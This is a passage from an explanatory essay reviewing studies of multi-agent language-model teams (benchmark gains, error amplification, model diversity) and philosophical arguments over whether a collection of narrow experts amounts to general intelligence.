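| **Hybrid** | 60.4% | 34.6% | 51.1% |

Financial analysis divides well among AI agents because one can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A centralised team of agents had a success rate 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent, which worked through these sources in sequence and didn't search widely enough.

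The planning tasks, set in the video game Minecraft, are sequential. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had substantial work to do, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

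On the other three benchmarks, the best reported gains were small. Decentralised teams gained about 3 points on web research and on workplace tasks, and independent teams gained less than 1 point on command-line tasks. The software results are uncertain because each combination was tested on only 20 problems. Across all benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, though some did much better and others much worse.

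Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict performance. It explains only about 37% of the variation, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, since OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone on financial analysis and still rose to 79% in centralised teams. The term for the threshold was also no longer statistically significant in the strictest check.

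The budgets weren't perfectly matched either. Centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, which suggests that they used more tokens in total. This makes the teams' losses on planning look worse and their gains on financial analysis somewhat less impressive.

In a stricter comparison, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested a single agent against five team designs, including debate and a chain of workers, with equal numbers of thinking tokens. The questions required several facts in sequence, such as who was born first among the directors of three films. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the best team design.

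They explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the set of messages that a team derives from C, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is the amount of information one thing provides about another. For example, a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader of the full text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

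Unlike ideal readers, real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text may help, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The theorem also applies only to messages derived from what the single agent already has. In financial analysis, agents search for new documents, so a team can find information that one agent never reached within its budget. The two studies are therefore compatible. Teams help most when a task divides into separate searches and least when it requires one unbroken chain of reasoning.

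### How errors spread in a team

Even a small error rate per step can ruin a long chain, so a team's design matters most where one agent relies on another's work. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of what the agents did. They can't refer to wrong final answers, because an agent that fails half its tasks could fail at most twice as often. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

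An orchestrator helps because it compares results before using them. Single agents lost track of facts they had already established in about 16–25% of cases, and centralised teams did so in 8.3%. But coordination can also introduce errors, such as two agents misunderstanding who does what. These coordination errors affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules.

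Messages also use up a fixed token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens therefore gives the single agent about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team 110. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns with the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, which predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. That leaves 31 tokens per turn, hardly enough for a sentence or two. Their budget was small by current standards, and a larger one would allow larger teams, but the number of turns would still grow faster than the number of agents.

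### Copies, mixtures and better orchestrators

The patchwork hypothesis requires agents with complementary skills, but most teams in these experiments consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

If the errors of every pair of agents have correlation c, then by a standard statistical formula, N agents provide as much information as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/c, however large N becomes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a law with the same limit to debate teams of up to 30 agents. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, c was 0.85 for teams from one model family, so even an unlimited number of agents would provide only as much information as 1.18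 independent ones. Mixing three families lowered c to 0.54 and raised the limit to 1.86.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents that differed in both model and assigned persona outperformed 16 identical ones. Mixing worked less well with small models in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which formed debate teams from two models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made only of its better model. The debates also used two to three times as many tokens as letting each agent correct its own work.

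Discussion can reduce the differences that make a mixed team useful. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team of identical models scored zero on at least one task, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. But the agents' solutions became more alike once they interacted, and on five of seven tasks the final answer was a copy of the best individual proposal at least 80% of the time. Whether debate helped depended on how easily the agents could find a mistake. Mixed teams produced a valid solution in all 10 debates on a packing problem with easily found mistakes, compared with 2 of 10 for teams of identical models. On a number puzzle where mistakes were hard to find, the mixed teams never succeeded, while teams of identical models did in 6 of 10 debates.

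A shared store of notes may preserve more of the benefit than debate does. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents on long research tasks wrote their findings to a common hub and read one another's. Every model did better in the largest mixed team than alone, and the weaker ones gained more than 10 percentage points. The hub resembles OpenCog's shared store, except that the agents write in ordinary language. Since the comparison is with a single agent, some of the gain may come from the team's extra computation.

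Some evidence also bears on the orchestrator that could supposedly turn a network into an AGI overnight. Kim and colleagues built centralised web-research teams from a strong and a weak model made by the same company. For all three companies, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong workers even beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%.

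In this small swap test, the teams gained more from better workers than from a better orchestrator. The sudden transition that Tomašev and colleagues describe would instead need a network whose agents already had nearly all the necessary skills and lacked only good management. However, the test covers one benchmark and varies coordination only by changing the orchestrator model, so a new method of coordination could still have a larger effect.

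## Whether a collection of experts counts as general intelligence

If good workers matter more than a good orchestrator, the extreme case is a system with a huge number of excellent specialists and almost nothing to join them. The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that such a system would be AGI. He calls it an archipelago of experts. It would have millions of modules, such as one for diagnosing diseases of the retina, another for planning supply chains, and another for reading legal documents. The modules would share no principles, and only "tenuous bridges" would connect them. If he is right, AGI needs hardly any architecture to connect its many parts.

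### The archipelago argument

1. Human expertise is mostly specific to its domain.
2. We call human experts intelligent.
3. Consistency requires us to say the same of machines that work the same way.
4. Therefore a large enough collection of narrow experts would have general intelligence.

Most of Kilov's evidence concerns premise 1. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody said it was relevant, 3 of 15 people found the solution. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found at least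 part of the solution in another.

Experts have similar trouble outside their specialties, and sometimes within them. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at *Where's Waldo?* puzzles. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones did. Experienced accountants had more difficulty than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that experts usually seem flexible because they have met so many variations and have a separate routine for each.

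He also suggests that luck may explain why a few scientists make one unifying discovery after another. He says that if 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 207, which helps his argument because luck would then produce more apparent geniuses. But even if luck determines who succeeds repeatedly, those scientists may still have made their discoveries by analogy. Kilov accepts that some genuine transfer between fields occurs.

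This evidence describes finished skills better than it describes how people acquire them. In one study, surgeons' years of practice did not predict their scores on a virtual-reality simulator, but previous experience with that simulator did. Their surgical skill didn't transfer, but practice on the new task apparently helped. A neurologist who is bad at cardiology could have trained as a cardiologist with the same brain. Kilov says little about how an archipelago of separate skills would acquire a new one.

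In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet had already given what is probably the best reply to premise 3. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used that ability to learn something else. A chess program's strength is not evidence of such an ability, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Consistency requires us to judge people and machines alike only if their performance is evidence of the same thing.

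### Doing more with less

Kilov was responding to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), which separates capability from intelligence. In that paper, a capability is success at some kind of task, while intelligence is a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and with little effort, using concepts that are easy to modify for new purposes. The paper summarises intelligence as doing "more with less".

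Krakauer and colleagues' main example is the inverse square law. If you double your distance from a source, its effect falls to a quarter, and physicists have applied this idea to gravity, electric forces, sound and light. A pocket calculator also contains clever methods, but it can't draw an analogy between two of them or adapt one into a new method. They also cite an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of paired symbols. Both could work out by trial and error which set applied, but people could learn this within minutes from spoken instructions.

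Kilov attributes to them the view that language models are "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". In their paper, however, they use the phrase about people, writing that a gifted mathematician is not just such an assemblage. They do compare the abilities of language models to those of calculators, and they consider intelligence in these models unproven.

Kilov's best objection is that their standard would disqualify most human thinking, which rarely resembles discovering a law of physics. They could answer that intelligence is a capacity people needn't always use. Someone following a familiar recipe isn't drawing analogies, but could learn a new recipe from a few sentences. The tumour experiments partly support this answer, because people who failed to notice the analogy could often use it once someone pointed it out. The requirement to use little energy is harder to defend. A machine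 that used a thousand times as much energy to draw the same analogies would be expensive to run, but it could solve the same problems.

### Block's stored table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that relies entirely on stored conversations. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After each new remark from the judge, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far.

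Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He says an intelligent machine would presumably have mechanisms for learning and solving problems.

Block also considered the objection that people might turn out to work like the table, which is much like Kilov's premise 3. He was not sure what he would say if they did. One option was to accept that "intelligence" refers to whatever process humans use, in which case the table would be intelligent too. But human experts, though brittle, don't look up complete conversations, and Block thought there was overwhelming evidence from psychology that people don't work like the table.

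The table can appear to learn. If the judge spends ten minutes explaining a new card game and then starts to play, the machine plays sensibly because the programmers listed that conversation too. No test within the hour could distinguish it from a person who had understood the rules. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, contrary to Block, that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

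Nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark reduces this number, but if the judge makes 50 remarks, the machine still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible.

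A real machine that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them, so it has to do more with less to some extent. But this doesn't mean it must use a few elegant principles. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network seemed to have formed a compact model of the board, but another study later described its contents as a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. A million rules of thumb would still be tiny compared with 10⁷⁵⁰ stored replies, so the size argument rules out Block's table but not Kilov's archipelago.

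### Coverage and acquisition

Coverage is the share of existing tasks that a system can do, and acquisition is its ability to learn others. Suppose a set of experts can do 95% of today's tasks but can never learn another, while a slow learner starts with no skills but can acquire any. Each year, new tasks replace 5% of the old ones, and the learner then masters 15% of the tasks it can't yet do.

| | Frozen experts | Slow learner |
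|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 95% | 0% |
| **After 5 years** | 74% | 51% |
| **After 8 years** | 63% | 64% |
| **After 10 years** | 57% | 69% |

The figures are invented, and a slower rate of change would favour the experts for longer. But a test of coverage today can't predict how the systems will rank in ten years. The result also depends on which 5% of tasks the experts lack. If one of the experts can build new experts, as in Drexler's automated development of services, the collection is not frozen, but that expert would be much less narrow than the others.

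Some definitions of intelligence cover only the ability to learn. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that the people usually called gifted are fast learners rather than "walking encyclopedias". *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures both what a system has acquired and how efficiently it acquires more. It treats the first as a stock, and defines the second as the increase in that stock divided by the energy dissipated in learning. A system that has stopped learning therefore still has some intelligence, although its acquisition efficiency is zero.

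The case of Henry Molaison supports keeping both measures. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test. It would be strange to call him unintelligent. However, he could follow new instructions and solve an unfamiliar problem while he kept it in mind, which Kilov's isolated modules might not be able to do.

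### What two definitions require

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. A system's score on one task is D ÷ (P + E), if we leave out the weight he gives to each task and the level of skill required. D is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its initial state and the simplest program that succeeds in training. P is the share of the solution already present in the system at the start, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training.

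Suppose D is 0.5, P is 0.1, and each training step adds 0.04 to E. A learner that needs 10 steps scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. One that needs 100 steps scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4), or about 0.12. If engineers have installed a complete solution in advance, both D and the score are zero. A collection of ready-made experts therefore gets no credit for the tasks it covers or for those it can't learn.

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces, such as a program for playing one game. The archipelago has only skill programs, so to count as intelligent under his formula, it would need another part that could turn experience into new ones. The verdict also depends on what counts as part of the system. A company that keeps training new experts acquires skills, even if the experts don't. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one, and *On a measure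 of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, raises doubts about whether the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if it has at least as wide a range of mental abilities as a well-educated person and is at least as good at each of them. They adapt tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which requires a system to keep learning from recent experience.

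The definition deliberately excludes the combined knowledge of all human experts, so a module for retinal diseases would add little or nothing to the score. A collection that could never learn would lose the 10% for memory storage, and probably some points for on-the-spot reasoning. Even a score of 90% can be misleading, because a system could reach it with no memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn would be a form of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

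They distrust some ways of combining parts, though they don't prescribe an architecture. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on a very long context window to compensate for poor long-term memory, or on a search tool to compensate for unreliable recall. Yet many of their sample questions require only a correct answer, such as the contents of yesterday's grocery list, which an agent could supply by keeping notes in a file. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another ambiguity, over whether a system may wait for a prompt or must act on its own initiative. If waiting is allowed, Kilov's experts could meet this requirement without a component that sets their goals.

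None of these authors discusses all three hard cases, but their criteria imply roughly the following verdicts.

| | Block's table | Experts that cover 95% and can't learn | Slow learner of any skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kilov** | Unclear, since it doesn't work like a human expert | General intelligence | Not until it has accumulated expertise |
| **Krakauer and colleagues** | Capable, not intelligent | Capable, not intelligent | General, but not quick enough |
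| **Chollet** | Zero, because its makers stored every answer | Zero or close to it | Low but positive |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Could pass any test of fixed length | At most 90%, so not AGI | Not AGI at first, and weak at remembering what it hears once |

### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

Kilov and Chollet could agree about everything a frozen archipelago would do and disagree only about whether to call it generally intelligent. Both would expect it to do very well on tasks its experts cover and badly on a task unlike any of them. The dispute over Block's lookup table is also about what "intelligent" means, as long as the test doesn't run past the hour the table covers.

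The disagreement between Kilov and Krakauer and colleagues is partly about facts. If a system's experts are completely isolated, its thousandth skill should take about as much training as its tenth. If the system reuses compact ideas, later skills should generally take less training, at least when they are related to earlier ones. An experimenter could test this by teaching a system a long series of skills in random order and counting the examples it needs for each.

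Another test would be to change the rules of a familiar task, such as bridge. A system that had reduced the game to a few reusable ideas should adapt after reading the new rule, while one with a separate routine for each situation should need to play many more games first. Human experts fall between the two, since they can understand the new rule at once but keep making moves that suited the old one.

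Kilov thinks current language models already resemble his archipelago. Their performance on unfamiliar games counts against the version in which the experts are isolated, because a model such as GPT-6 Astra has to work out the rules and goals while it plays. It could still be using many narrow patterns, but it must combine them in ways that nobody prepared for that game.
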